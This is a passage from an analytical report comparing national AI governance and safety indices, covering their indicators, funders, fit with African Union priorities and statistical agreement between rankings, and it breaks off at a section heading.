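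Even Ethiopia's income label is a little uncertain. The World Bank left the country unclassified last year to allow time to choose an exchange rate, which heavily affects income per person in dollars. Its Ethiopia office told the Ethiopian newspaper The Reporter (2025) that the gap between the official and parallel rates had exceeded 100% before the currency reform of July 2024. The medical society's copy of the July 2026 list puts Ethiopia back among low-income countries, but an American pharmacy school accreditor's copy, ACPE's *World Bank List of Economies July 2026* (2026), leaves its entry blank. The World Internet Conference combines the two lowest income groups, so it does not have to decide which one Ethiopia belongs to.

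Viet Nam is just above the income threshold. It became upper-middle-income on 1 July 2026, with an income per person of $4,970, according to Laotian Times' *Vietnam, Philippines Reach Upper-Middle-Income Status as Laos Eyes 2035 Target* (2026). For 30 of the 32 months in which the researchers looked for enforcement and other actions, it was in the same income group as Egypt and India. If they had used its earlier classification, the bottom group would have been a third larger, and the group's average might have changed noticeably.

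Small differences also look big because the bottom group has only three countries. The verification dimension has three indicators, so the group has nine ratings there, and changing one from B to A raises its share of A ratings by 11 percentage points. The same change in the high-income group would add less than three points.

An average can also completely hide a low-income country's result. Suppose India had stable arrangements on 12 of the 22 indicators, Egypt on 5 and Ethiopia on 1. Together they would have 18 of 66 ratings in the top tiers, or 27%. Three countries with 6 each would have the same average.

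India, Egypt and Ethiopia are not typical either. India has an AI safety institute, Egypt is one of four countries with full marks for policy capacity from Oxford Insights, and Ethiopia ranks second among the 17 low-income countries in the Global Index. The World Internet Conference chose countries partly by how much public information they had, which tends to exclude the states with the weakest institutions. EU regulations raise the scores of France, Germany and Italy, as they do for some rich countries in the Global Index.

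If Ethiopia reaches a top tier on some indicator, a low-income state can do so, and others might ask how it did. But the ratings can't show how ready low-income states are in general, and the World Internet Conference doesn't extend its findings to countries outside the sample.

### The same group's 2025 index

The *Global Index for AI Safety* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, February 2025), an offshoot of the same team's AGILE Index, scores 40 countries from 0 to 100. The United States leads with 76.0, followed by the United Kingdom (74.6) and China (72.7), and Peru comes last with 15.8. The index covers no low-income states. India, a lower-middle-income country, is the only one included from below the upper-middle-income group.

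The two assessments differ on points that matter a good deal for poorer countries:

| | *Global Index for AI Safety*, 2025 | World Internet Conference assessment, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 40, none low-income | 24, one low-income |
| Result | One score per country, in order | A tier on each indicator, no country total |
| General cybersecurity laws | Count as safety laws | Don't count |
| AI incidents on record | Lower the score | Can raise a tier, if the government published how it dealt with them |
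| Safety research | A sixth of the framework, measured by papers and patents | One indicator of 22, based mainly on public research bodies, funding and reports |
| Existential risk | One of six pillars | No indicator of its own |

The most useful change is in how incidents count. The 2025 index draws on an OECD database of reported AI incidents, so it has the same detection bias as the Global Index's penalty for harmful uses. The new rules reward a government for dealing with an incident publicly.

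Excluding general cybersecurity law is also an improvement. Zeng and colleagues' 2025 list of safety laws includes a South African cybercrime bill from 2017, and they concede that few of the listed laws target AI safety specifically. Their list of safety institutions similarly includes Argentina's Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security, citing a government announcement about tools against cybercrime. The unit appears to use AI for policing rather than to test whether AI is safe. Its inclusion probably explains why Argentina ranks 13th, ahead of Italy and India, since Argentina had joined none of the ten international activities the index tracks and had none of the listed laws or frameworks.

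Scores for governments made up 60% of the existential risk pillar, and every government scored zero. The other 40% came from another organisation's grades for six companies in the United States, the United Kingdom and China, so a country without a leading developer had no obvious way to earn those points.

Twenty-one countries appear in both assessments. The 2026 sample drops 19, many of them European, and adds Egypt, Ethiopia and Viet Nam. Comparing the two assessments doesn't measure progress, because the questions, the scale and half the countries changed. The additions do fit the Conference's concerns, since its 2025 report on AI safety and governance listed differences in national capacity as one of four main challenges, according to China Daily (2025).

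### Which indicators matter to a country that only imports AI

No low-income country hosts a frontier developer, so it is fair to ask how much of the framework applies to one. The 22 indicators can be sorted roughly by how useful they are to a state that buys its AI abroad:

| Use to an importing state | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Needed whatever the state's AI industry | Incident reporting; emergency response; cross-border information sharing and exercises; risk monitoring; public consultation and complaints |
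| Needed, with the emphasis on buyers and users | Laws; coordination between agencies; resources and government use of AI; disclosure; independent verification; deployment controls; registration and auditing; legal responsibilities; data and supply chains; rules for agents; cross-border enforcement |
| Mostly useful to states with developers or a large research base | Safety research; benchmarks and datasets; red teaming and system evaluation |
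| Useful but less urgent | Standard-setting; participation in international bodies; capacity-building for others |

Placing safety evaluation in the third row is debatable, because local tests can catch failures that foreign laboratories miss. Under the tier rules, Ovanda could reach tier B for red teaming just by having its linguists try to provoke a health chatbot into giving dangerous advice and publish the results. Much of the rest of the technical dimension is out of Ovanda's reach. To get an S for benchmarks, for example, a country needs a foreign institution to have used one of its benchmarks or datasets.

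The conditions also fit importing countries badly in less obvious ways. On disclosure, a government could require foreign suppliers to label AI-generated content, issue guidance and enforce the rule, yet stay in tier B because no domestic organisation had published a transparency report or safety commitment. On data and supply chains, tier B requires rules on training data, most of which companies collect and process elsewhere. A state that had no such rules but set strict security requirements for the AI it buys would get a C, although importers have the most influence through procurement. On capacity-building, tier A requires a country to host, run or fund training for other countries, so a low-income government that only trained its own officials could not reach it, however good the training.

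Cross-border enforcement matters most to countries that import AI, since the company responsible for a harmful system is usually abroad. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries have stable arrangements for it. Tier A requires both cooperation with another country, such as a joint investigation, and a ruling or decision concerning a foreign provider. A small regulator may find either difficult without a larger partner.

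Incident reporting, emergency response and information sharing matter in every country because a model can cause harm far from where it was built. The World Internet Conference judges that criminal misuse, false information and failures in critical systems are already causing damage, and that deepfake fraud and flaws in the software behind AI agents can spread quickly from one system to another. A gang that clones voices to empty mobile-money accounts in one country can try the same fraud in a neighbouring country a week later. If the first country's regulator can receive reports and has someone to pass them to, the second country can warn people before the calls start. Only 6 of the 24 countries have stable incident reporting, 7 have stable arrangements for sharing information and holding joint exercises, and 10 have them for emergency response.

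These are also among the cheaper things to build. If Ovanda's authority had published an account of the bank case, the country would already be in tier C for both incident reporting and emergency response. A reporting channel and a legal duty to use it would raise incident reporting to tier A. The duty would have to apply to the banks, hospitals and ministries that use AI, since the developers are out of reach. An emergency plan that covers AI and a written review of what went wrong at the bank would raise emergency response to tier A.

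Information sharing is harder for a country to improve alone, because tier A requires a multinational exercise with an AI scenario. The World Internet Conference points to public health as a model, where the World Health Organization ran the Polaris II exercise in April 2026 to test how countries exchange information and move staff during an outbreak. Ovanda would need its neighbours, or a regional emergency network, to organise a similar exercise for AI.

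## Who writes the indicators, and whose priorities they carry

The World Internet Conference gives a country credit for training other countries, while the Global Index on Responsible AI has no indicator for such help. The difference comes from the organisations that wrote the indicators and the texts or theories they started with.

Critics often argue that AI rankings and safety tests bring rich countries' priorities into poor ones. Comparing what the indices reward with what poorer states request in their own documents gives at least a rough test of this claim.

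### Publishers and their starting points

Some publishers have an obvious stake in what their indices find. WITSA (2026), an international federation of IT industry associations, published an index in September that scores 105 economies on 83 indicators. Its main finding is that the formation of AI companies and the capital behind them do most to determine a country's standing. National strategies and data rules are among the factors that least distinguish one country from another.

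One might expect an IT industry federation to reach that conclusion, and the argument has a statistical weakness. If nearly every country has a data law, such laws can't explain why one country ranks above another, however many people they protect. Rich countries also tend to have more start-ups and higher scores on everything else, so the correlation doesn't show that start-ups come first.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy campaigns for the kind of policies it scores. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) ranks 80 countries and also sets out demands, such as support for the international AI treaty and a duty to shut systems down when necessary. The Center's researchers revised their questions to follow UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and resolutions on facial recognition and generative AI from the Global Privacy Assembly, a forum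 of data protection authorities. A senior UNESCO official then endorsed the index. The Center is American, but more than 1,000 people from over 120 countries contributed to the index.

| Instrument | Publisher | Starting text or theory | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI Readiness Index | Oxford Insights, a consultancy that works for governments | Its own question about using AI for public benefit | Infrastructure and the AI economy make up half the score |
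| AI Preparedness Index | IMF | Economic research on AI, jobs and growth | Infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation, in equal parts |
| OECD.AI Index | OECD, whose 38 members include no low-income state | The OECD's recommendation on AI | Progress on that recommendation |
| Global Index on Responsible AI | Global Center on AI Governance, South Africa | UNESCO's Recommendation | Government rules and programmes make up 60% of the score |
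| AI and Democratic Values Index | Center for AI and Digital Policy, a US non-profit | Human rights, UNESCO's Recommendation and privacy resolutions | Endorsed principles, public participation, independent oversight |
| AGILE Index and the World Internet Conference assessment | Beijing institutes and the Conference | Their authors' own frameworks | AI development and governance tools (AGILE); documented arrangements (the Conference) |
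| WITSA's index | WITSA | A theory of how AI industries grow | Seven capabilities, with company formation treated as decisive |

None of these publishers is based in a low-income country. The closest is the Global Center on AI Governance, in South Africa, which is an upper-middle-income country.

Publishing an index has also become easy. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026), from a project in Portland, Oregon, scores 31 jurisdictions on how prepared they are for the possibility that AI systems might one day have feelings. Rost followed the standard OECD and European Commission handbook for composite indices and used a language model to help with the scoring. The United Kingdom ranked first with 49 out of 100, though Rost presents the results as preliminary. The handbook helps authors weight and combine indicators properly, but following it doesn't establish that the subject should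 matter to a minister in Malawi.

### Who pays for the Global Index

South African researchers lead the Global Index, but much of the money comes from abroad. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), which funds research in developing countries, paid for the first edition together with Global Affairs Canada and the American aid agency USAID. France gave support through the Paris Peace Forum, according to IDRC's *The Global Index on Responsible AI calls for better human rights protections*. Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2024) also acknowledge the IDRC and USAID grants in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2024*.

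USAID has since closed. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) lists IDRC and the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office as the current funders. The Center worked on the second edition in a consortium with the East-West Management Institute, an American non-profit, and ten regional research hubs, according to the project page of AI4D, the funders' AI research programme.

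The Center has other partners with an interest in AI rules. It has worked with Google on training for African data protection authorities, and with Meta on aligning AI governance across Africa, the Middle East and Türkiye. These projects are separate from the index, but they are relevant to judging its independence.

Foreign funding alone doesn't show foreign control. Among the funders, the UK ranks seventh, but Canada ranks 25th, behind Brazil, Chile and Uruguay. The Center also publishes its formulas and evidence, so critics can check for favouritism. But donor governments might care about more than ranks. An index with no indicator for helping poorer countries suits every donor, whether or not any of them asked for the omission.

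### From UNESCO's text to 38 indicators

UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation in November 2021. Adeleke and colleagues publish a table that matches their indicators to ten of its principles and eleven of its policy areas. Nineteen of these 21 headings have at least one indicator. Some examples show how much of the original each indicator keeps:

| Heading in the Recommendation | Matching indicators in the Global Index |
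|---|---|
| Responsibility and accountability | Transparency; redress and remedy; disclosure of government systems |
| Culture | Cultural and linguistic diversity |
| Data governance, including quality and sovereignty | Data protection; data sharing and access |
| Education and research | AI literacy |
| Health and social well-being | None |
| Development and international cooperation | None |

The headings on culture and accountability lose little in the conversion. Data governance loses more, because a country can get credit for good privacy law and a working data exchange system even if foreign companies hold most of its data. Under education and research, a country gets credit for teaching people about AI but not for building laboratories.

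The makers also added indicators for public procurement and public-sector skills, which don't appear in the matching table. These are among the most useful indicators for a government that buys its AI abroad. For the penalty on harmful government uses, Adeleke and colleagues drew on the EU AI Act's list of unacceptable risks. They also included weapons, though the Act doesn't apply to military uses.

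Of the index's gaps, the one on international cooperation affects low-income states most. In that part of the Recommendation, UNESCO's members agreed that they should contribute expertise, funding, data and infrastructure to AI for development, especially in the poorest countries. The index turns much of the rest of the document into domestic duties for each government. It therefore ranks Norway first and South Sudan last without recording whether Norway has helped any low-income country govern AI, or whether South Sudan has received the help that members agreed they should give.

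Naser Faruqui, an IDRC director, called the need for international cooperation "a key finding" of the first edition, but the second edition still doesn't score countries on international cooperation.

There are practical reasons for leaving out aid to other countries. Aid passes through several ministries and international bodies, so a researcher in one country would struggle to trace it, and two countries might claim credit for the same project. But other publishers have found ways to measure it. Adeleke and colleagues list international cooperation among the areas the OECD.AI Index covers, and the World Internet Conference scores training for other countries. Outside AI, the Center for Global Development, an American think tank, has scored rich countries since 2003 on how far their policies help poorer ones.

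The Conference's choice may reflect a national priority too. In 2024 China led a UN General Assembly resolution on cooperation in AI capacity-building, and several of the report's authors work at Beijing institutions. That doesn't make the indicator a bad one, because low-income states have asked for this kind of help.

### How a technical choice becomes a norm

In *Indicators as a Technology of Global Governance* (2012), the legal scholars Kevin Davis and Benedict Kingsbury and the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry use "indicator" to mean something close to a whole index: a named set of rank-ordered data that simplifies a complicated subject and lets people judge countries against a standard. They argue that the standard often carries a theory of what a good society looks like, which readers may accept without noticing. A publisher with no authority over a government can influence it this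 way, because officials who would reject an instruction from abroad may treat a score as a fact.

In the Global Index, a law earns only two points more than a non-binding strategy for its document type. A country that replaced non-binding strategies with laws on all 17 policy indicators would add about 5.5 points to its final score out of 100 from the change in document type.

The distinction between binding and non-binding rules becomes more important in coverage. Adams and colleagues reported that frameworks are non-binding far more often in the Global South than in the Global North. According to the announcement in the EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, the global race to govern AI is "leaving many regions behind". "Behind" here describes countries that rely mainly on principles, strategies and voluntary measures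 instead of enforceable rules. Someone who reads only the announcement would reasonably conclude that good governance means passing a law, although the formula values a law only slightly more than a strategy. Financial Nigeria, a business publication, likewise reported that enforcement and oversight weren't keeping pace with strategies and laws.

The preference for binding rules is defensible. If an automated system wrongly refuses someone a loan, that person needs a right that a court will enforce. But the preference is still a judgement about how to govern, and other publishers don't all share it. Oxford Insights, for example, tries not to favour laws over voluntary programmes.

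Merry's *The Seductions of Quantification* (2016) helps explain why such judgements persist. It studies how international bodies measure violence against women, human trafficking and human rights. Merry describes "data inertia", the tendency to measure what existing data already cover, and "expertise inertia", the tendency for people with experience of earlier measurement projects to design the next ones.

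AI indices often show data inertia, reusing figures that already exist. The Global Index takes its data on all 15 enabling conditions from other organisations, and the IMF still uses survey answers from before 2020. No index covers regulators' dealings with foreign suppliers, because nobody already collects comparable figures on them.

The evidence for expertise inertia is more mixed. Researchers for the Global Index must complete its questionnaires in English, so fewer people qualify in French-speaking countries such as Chad and Niger. But the Center recruited them through an open call that attracted more than 1,000 applicants, and it revised the framework after consulting regional partners. Writing the questions still takes skills and contacts that few people in low-income states have had a chance to acquire.

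### What African governments ask for

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) is the best single statement of what poorer states want from AI. The Union's Executive Council adopted it in Accra in July 2024, after consultations on African needs that Akana and King'ori note in *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*. The OECD's policy database entry, *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), lists the implementation period as 2025 to 2030. Most low-income countries are African, but most of the Union's 55 members are not low-income, so the document may reflect Kenya's or Egypt's priorities more than Burundi's.

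Its fifteen action areas fall roughly into three groups. Eight concern building or using AI, for example in farming and small businesses. Four concern governing it, through regulation, ethical principles, technical standards and protection against false information. The other three concern cooperation and a stronger African voice in international talks.

| What the African Union asks for | Closest match in the indices | Fit |
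|---|---|---|
| Independent oversight, redress, procurement standards and public registers of government AI | Global Index indicators on redress, procurement and disclosure | Close |
| AI that works in African languages and protects women and children | Global Index indicators on language, gender and children's rights | Close |
| Computing, datasets and skills | Infrastructure and skills in the Oxford Insights and IMF indices | Close |
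| AI for farming, health, education and climate adaptation | Oxford Insights' measure of AI use across the economy | Loose, since the Global Index has no health indicator |
| Cooperation between African countries | Agreements between governments, in the Oxford Insights index | Partial, since voluntary regional strategies earn nothing in the Global Index |
| Money, data and technical help from partners | Training for other countries, in the World Internet Conference assessment | Weak |
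| Protection of indigenous knowledge from misuse by AI companies | No dedicated indicator in the main indices | Missing |

The criticism that the indices impose outside priorities is only partly right. The African Union wants its members to keep public registers that list the AI systems in use, the people they may affect, any incidents, and how to complain. The Global Index scores countries on almost the same thing, and its researchers found no such requirement in any African country they covered. A low score on that indicator therefore shows a gap that African governments themselves have said they want to close.

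Overall, however, the British consultancy's priorities are closer to the African Union's than the South African centre's are. Oxford Insights gives half its score to infrastructure and the AI economy, and more than half of the Union's action areas concern building and using AI. The comparison is rough, since the Union's strategy lists governance first and doesn't weight its areas. This similarity also doesn't make the Oxford index a better measure of governance capacity, because a state can want more AI without being able to oversee what it already has.

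Rwanda's national AI policy, approved by its cabinet in 2023, has a similar balance. Its priorities are skills, infrastructure and computing, data, AI adoption in the public sector and by companies, and practical ethical guidelines. Rwanda prepared the policy with help from Germany's development agency, so national strategies can carry outside influence, as indices can.

The agreement between the Union and the Global Index is also less independent than it looks. The African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) acknowledges technical and financial support from UNESCO. In the final version, the Union thanks a Rachel Adams for her contribution, who appears to be the head of the Global Center on AI Governance. The strategy also names the African Observatory on Responsible AI, which the Center runs with money from IDRC and the British government, as an organisation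 that should help carry it out. When two documents share advisers and a founding text, their agreement is weaker evidence of what governments would have asked for unprompted.

A 2021 UNESCO survey of 32 African countries gives somewhat more direct evidence, although UNESCO chose the questions. According to the African Union, the survey found a need for laws on AI, for more capacity among civil servants, judges and members of parliament, and for cooperation on data protection. The Global Index covers some of these needs. For public-sector skills, a country with a single framework gets full credit only if that framework covers both the civil service and the judiciary. The index gives no credit for covering members of parliament, although they have to write the laws it rewards.

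Some of the African Union's goals would be hard to fit into any national score. It wants African states to share computing and data, because few could afford enough alone, and it wants most investment to come from African governments and companies so that the continent keeps control. An index that adds up private investment would count a foreign takeover of a start-up the same as a local bank's loan to it.

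### Whether the safety agenda overlooks African harms

Liz Orembo of Research ICT Africa applies a similar criticism to tests of frontier AI in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026). Orembo separates model risks, which come from what a system can do, from deployment risks, which arise when particular institutions use it on particular people. Help with making a biological weapon is a model risk. Deployment risks include a credit-scoring system that shuts out informal workers and a welfare system that offers no appeal.

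She argues that because safety institutes mostly test model risks and few countries in the Global South belong to their network, deployment failures in those countries produce little official evidence. Without that evidence, in her view, the failures are left out of the tests and standards that everyone later adopts. A model can pass every frontier evaluation and still do damage in a clinic where nobody tested it in the language used there, because risk "does not reside in code alone".

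Orembo also argues that common safety measures depend on institutions that many countries lack. A transparency report can change a company's behaviour if journalists read it, a regulator investigates and a court can impose a fine, but it changes very little where none of this happens.

She accepts that frontier risks are legitimate concerns. But her two kinds of risk overlap somewhat. A translation model that confuses two diseases in a local language is faulty before any clinic installs it, and better laboratory tests could find the fault. A model that can break into computer networks is a greater danger to a bank in Lilongwe with two security staff than to one in London with two hundred. Low-income countries may need the results of frontier tests as much as anyone, even if they can't run the tests themselves.

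Poorer states had a say in the international standards on AI, which is good evidence against the claim that rights standards for AI are purely Western. Each UNESCO member has one vote in the body that adopted the Recommendation, and in 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted both the Chinese resolution on capacity-building and an American one on safe and trustworthy AI without a vote. This is a weaker defence of the indices, because governments approved the whole Recommendation, including the part on cooperation that the Global Index doesn't score, and nobody asked them to approve the indicators or weights. Giving governments that power could make the indices worse, since many would probably choose indicators on which they already did well.

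UN approval doesn't resolve Orembo's complaint about safety institutes, because they are outside the UN system. She reports that at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, a Pakistani delegate objected that a small group of countries and companies writes the safety standards. The organisers had built the safety session around making national frameworks compatible, so participants spent little time discussing what should count as a safety problem.

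The Geneva meeting also offers some evidence against her title. A UN scientific panel presented a preliminary report there, which found that AI risks fall disproportionately on the Global South and gave examples such as machine translations that rendered "antibiotics" as "insecticides". People in part of the international system evidently recognize these harms, even if the safety institutes seldom test for them.

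Others reply that researchers in the South already lead some of this work. The Global Center on AI Governance, which produces the Global Index, also helped found the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI in February 2026. The network has fifteen organisations, and its founders come largely from South Africa, India and Brazil. These countries have large universities and diplomatic influence that low-income states mostly lack, so Southern leadership doesn't guarantee that anyone from South Sudan or Niger had a say.

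The reply that African countries need protection from AI too has the most support. In its strategy, the African Union warns of unlawful surveillance, scams that target women and girls, election manipulation, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It took part of its list of threats from a British government paper on generative AI, but added harms of its own, including the misuse of indigenous knowledge. Although the borrowing could suggest that the concerns came from abroad, fraud does its victims the same harm whoever described it first.

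Orembo and the frontier testers disagree mainly over where to spend scarce money and people. She proposes a regional safety institute under the African Union to test imported systems in African languages and working conditions. The Union had already called for a centre of excellence on AI safety and security, an annual conference and an expert group on AI and peace. Either kind of body could also supply the evidence that indicators need.

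Some of that evidence is starting to appear. The Global Center and the University of Cape Town run an African hub on AI safety, with money from IDRC and the British government. Its researchers are working with community organisations to compile registers of AI harms to women and girls. If local groups in Mozambique or Uganda kept similar registers, index authors could score governments on how often they acted on the recorded cases.

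## Do the scores track real capability?

Local registers of AI harms would also let researchers check whether governments with high scores handle those harms better than governments with low scores. Nobody appears to have done this for any AI index. The evidence so far on construct validity, meaning whether an index measures what it is supposed to, is more indirect. Researchers have compared the indices with one another and with national income, and one group has tested whether a country's score predicts later changes in its online public services.

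### Agreement between indices

If several indices measure the same thing well, they should give similar results. Levy Yeyati checked this with correlation coefficients. A coefficient of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means countries that score high on one index tend to score low on the other.

Levy Yeyati began with the indices from Oxford Insights, the IMF and Tortoise, Stanford's vibrancy tool, and the OECD's Going Digital Toolkit, a set of statistics on digital economies. The average correlation between pairs of these five was 0.47, and it fell to 0.33 when he added AGILE and the Global Index on Responsible AI. He repeats both figures in a peer-reviewed version that the Inter-American Development Bank published in March 2026.

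He writes the averages as percentages and concludes that the rankings often disagree as much as they agree. That overstates the problem, because even two unrelated rankings, with a correlation of zero, would put a random pair of countries in the same order half the time. If scores follow a bell-shaped distribution, two indices with a correlation of 0.47 put about two in three pairs of countries in the same order. At 0.93, the share is about seven in eight.

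The averages also hide large differences between pairs of indices. The last column of the table gives the size of the smaller sample in each pair, which is the most countries both indices could have scored.

| Pair of indices | Correlation | Most countries in common |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Insights and IMF | 0.93 | 174 |
| Tortoise and Stanford | 0.88 | 36 |
| IMF and AGILE | 0.72 | 40 |
| Oxford Insights and AGILE | 0.50 | 40 |
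| IMF and Stanford | 0.32 | 36 |
| Tortoise and OECD Going Digital | 0.05 | 44 |
| Global Index on Responsible AI and Stanford | −0.44 | 36 |

Only the 0.93 correlation between the Oxford Insights and IMF scores covers a substantial number of low-income countries. The others come mostly from richer countries with active AI industries, so they aren't directly comparable. Correlations tend to be lower among similar countries, because small errors in the scores are large relative to the real differences between them.

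The same effect makes the 0.93 less reassuring for poor countries. A high correlation across 174 countries mostly shows that both indices separate countries as far apart as Denmark and Chad. If low-income countries differ from one another a third as much as countries worldwide do, and the scores contain the same amount of random error, the correlation among low-income countries would be about 0.60. A donor choosing between Malawi and Mozambique should therefore trust the agreement between the indices much less than the 0.93 suggests.

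The average of 0.33 also mixes indices with different aims. Portulans Institute classes the Oxford, IMF and Stanford rankings as measures of AI development and adoption, and the Global Index as a measure of governance and responsibility. There is no reason to expect a ranking of research output to match a ranking of rights protections, and a close match would probably mean that one of them was measuring the wrong thing. Levy Yeyati himself points out that the OECD toolkit isn't an AI index.

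He reasonably replies that indices differ even when they are meant to measure similar things. Their scores for innovation and research have an average correlation of only 0.58. But these scores measure less similar things than their labels suggest. The IMF's score also covers economic integration, and its correlation with Stanford's research score is 0.02.

### Agreement on governance

The most relevant comparison for governance capacity is in Levy Yeyati's appendix, where he correlates only the parts of each index that deal with government and regulation:

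| Part of an index | Correlation with Oxford's governance and ethics score | Correlation with IMF's regulation and ethics score |
|---|---|---|
| IMF, regulation and ethics | 0.85 | – |
| Global Index, government frameworks | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Global Index, government actions | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Tortoise, government strategy | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| AGILE, governance effectiveness | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| AGILE, governance instruments | 0.15 | 0.31 |
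| AGILE, governance environment | 0.02 | −0.15 |

The scores from Oxford Insights, the IMF and the Global Index agree quite well here. The agreement between the IMF and the Global Index is the most interesting, because the IMF relies mostly on opinions of government and the Global Index on published documents. When two such different methods give similar results, the results are more likely to reflect something real.

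The table also casts doubt on the finding that the Global Index barely correlates with the others. Its governance scores match those of Oxford and the IMF closely, so its overall scores should match theirs reasonably well too. Yet the eleven pairs that involve AGILE or the Global Index must average only about 0.20 for the overall mean to be 0.33. A mistake in matching scores to countries could explain this. Until someone repeats the calculation, the −0.44 deserves little weight.

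AGILE's score for governance effectiveness correlates weakly with everything else in the table, although its name comes closest to describing working capacity. Either AGILE measures something the others don't or its score is unreliable, and a sample of 40 countries is too small and too unusual to show which.

The sample sizes also look odd. In the notes to one chart, Levy Yeyati lists 364 countries for Oxford Insights, 274 for the Global Index and 78 for AGILE. Each figure is two less than twice the number of countries the index covers, so most countries probably appear twice in his data. Entering every country twice doesn't change a correlation, but it makes the result look more statistically certain than it is.

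The comparison also uses outdated editions of both indices: the 2023 Oxford index and the first Global Index. Both publishers have since changed their methods substantially, so the 0.93 was not calculated with the current Oxford method.

### A study that found strong agreement

Sadegh-Zadeh, Kello and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Is a new world order taking shape in the age of AI?* (2026), using the same edition of the Oxford index. They compared the Oxford index with the IMF's index, the United Nations' index of online government, broadband subscriptions per 100 people, and a composite they made from Stanford data on investment, publications, skills and policies. About 149 countries had data on all the main measures.

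Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues used Cronbach's alpha to test how consistently their five measures move together, and report a value of 0.93. That implies an average correlation of about 0.73 between the measures, much higher than Levy Yeyati's 0.47. A single underlying factor accounted for about 76% of the variation, and they interpret it as national AI capacity.

The common factor could just as well be general digital development, since broadband subscriptions and online government services aren't measures of AI. Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues also left out every index that focuses on rights or AI governance. The two studies' results differ mainly because one combined very different instruments and the other chose similar ones. Neither result shows that any of the indices measures a state's ability to govern AI.

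Indices can also agree because they share data. According to *Data Critique*, the 2024 Oxford index used data from the Global Index and the World Bank's governance indicators. The IMF also uses World Bank governance data. Oxford's 2023 edition predates the Global Index but probably drew on the World Bank too. If two indices include the same rating of government effectiveness, an error in that rating moves both scores in the same direction.

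In 2023, Tero Erkkilä, a political scientist at the University of Helsinki, examined the make-up and data sources of global rankings in fields such as competitiveness and innovation, and argued that AI rankings largely continue them. In his view, AI rankings push AI policy towards existing ideas about economic competitiveness. Several indices could therefore agree because they inherited the same idea of a successful country.

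### Whether the scores add anything to national income

The indices might mostly measure wealth. Levy Yeyati tested each one against the logarithm of GDP per person, adjusting for whether a country is in Latin America and the Caribbean. The table shows the R squared, the share of variation in scores that income and region together account for. The last column, calculated from his results, shows how many more points a country tends to score if its income per person is twice as high.

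| Index | R squared | Extra points for double the income |
|---|---|---|
| IMF | 0.43 | 4.7 |
| Oxford Insights | 0.39 | 4.9 |
| Global Index on Responsible AI | 0.36 | 5.6 |
| AGILE | 0.33 | 2.2 |
| OECD Going Digital | 0.23 | 2.7 |
| Tortoise | 0.18 | 2.6 |
| Stanford | 0.03 | 1.0 |

On the Oxford index, a country with $16,000 of income per person would tend to score about 19 points higher than one with $1,000. The link between income and score is weakest for the Tortoise index and the Stanford tool, which reward research and industry. India ranks 4th on the Stanford tool despite its low income per person.

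In the main text, however, Levy Yeyati calls the correlation between income and the indices "mostly rather weak". His supporting table covers only their innovation and research scores, and even there the correlations with GDP reach 0.59 for Oxford Insights and 0.70 for the IMF and AGILE. In his notes on the regressions, he calls the relationship strong. The regressions are better evidence because they use whole indices, although the duplicate entries may exaggerate their statistical significance.

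Income and region leave more than half of the variation in scores unexplained, even for the IMF's index. R squared can't show how much of the rest comes from real differences in capacity and how much from errors in the data or odd effects of the scoring rules.

*Measuring governance or wealth?* (Brik, 2026, *Policy & Internet*) directly tests the construct validity of AI readiness indices. Shin (2026), in *Beyond headcount and human capital*, cites it as finding that the indices vary closely with both wealth and the quality of government, so we can't assume they add information beyond income. Shin gives no figures from Brik's study, so the citation supports the direction of the finding but not its size.

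### Why a link with income can be legitimate

A valid measure of regulatory capacity should correlate with income, because inspectors, courts and computers cost money, and a government that can't pay its staff regularly will struggle to regulate anything. The correlation alone therefore doesn't show that the scores are flawed.

The link between scores and income is a problem if an index only reproduces income, because a donor could then use GDP figures and save the cost of collecting the index. In the Global Index, part of the link also comes from imputation, the use of estimates to fill in missing data.

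To find out whether a score adds information, researchers would need an outcome that they had measured independently, such as the share of complaints about automated decisions that a regulator resolves within six months. They could then estimate this equation across countries:

Outcome = a + b × log(income per person) + c × index score + error

If c is reliably positive, higher scores go with better outcomes among countries of similar income. The researchers should also check whether adding the score improves predictions for countries left out of the calculation, since an extra variable almost always improves the fit for the countries included.

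In a test of this type, Shin found that a measure of population adjusted for health, education and employment explained 84.9% of the variation in economic output across 144 countries. Adding the IMF's scores for infrastructure, innovation and regulation raised the figure to 88.2% and reduced the typical error in predicting a country left out of the calculation by about 11%. Those parts of the IMF index therefore add some information about output beyond what the population measure provides.

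But the outcome was GDP, so the test doesn't show that countries with high regulation scores regulate effectively. Shin doesn't claim that it does, and also found no support in the data for the idea that technology and good rules reinforce each other.

### Rwanda and the gap between actual and expected scores

In the World Bank's *AI readiness is a policy choice*, economist Pierre Mandon removes the effect of development in another way, by comparing IMF scores with the diversity and sophistication of each country's exports and research. Twenty-four countries score well above expectations, and Rwanda is the only low-income country among them.

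Mandon finds that the regulation and ethics component contributes most to these high scores at every income level. He concludes that governments should work on governance before infrastructure, and cites the responsible AI offices and privacy laws in Rwanda and Ghana.

The IMF's data can't support this advice, though it may well be good. The IMF's regulation score reflects general opinions of government, not AI offices or privacy laws, so Rwanda's high score probably shows that people rated its government well for other reasons. The gap between a country's actual and expected scores also reflects everything left out of the comparison, including data errors, so it isn't a direct measure of policy choices.

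Rwanda also leads the low-income group on the 2025 Oxford index and the 2026 Global Index, so three instruments that use partly different evidence give the same result. This is a good reason to study Rwanda's institutions closely, and visiting its regulators would reveal more than a fourth index would.

### Whether the scores predict performance

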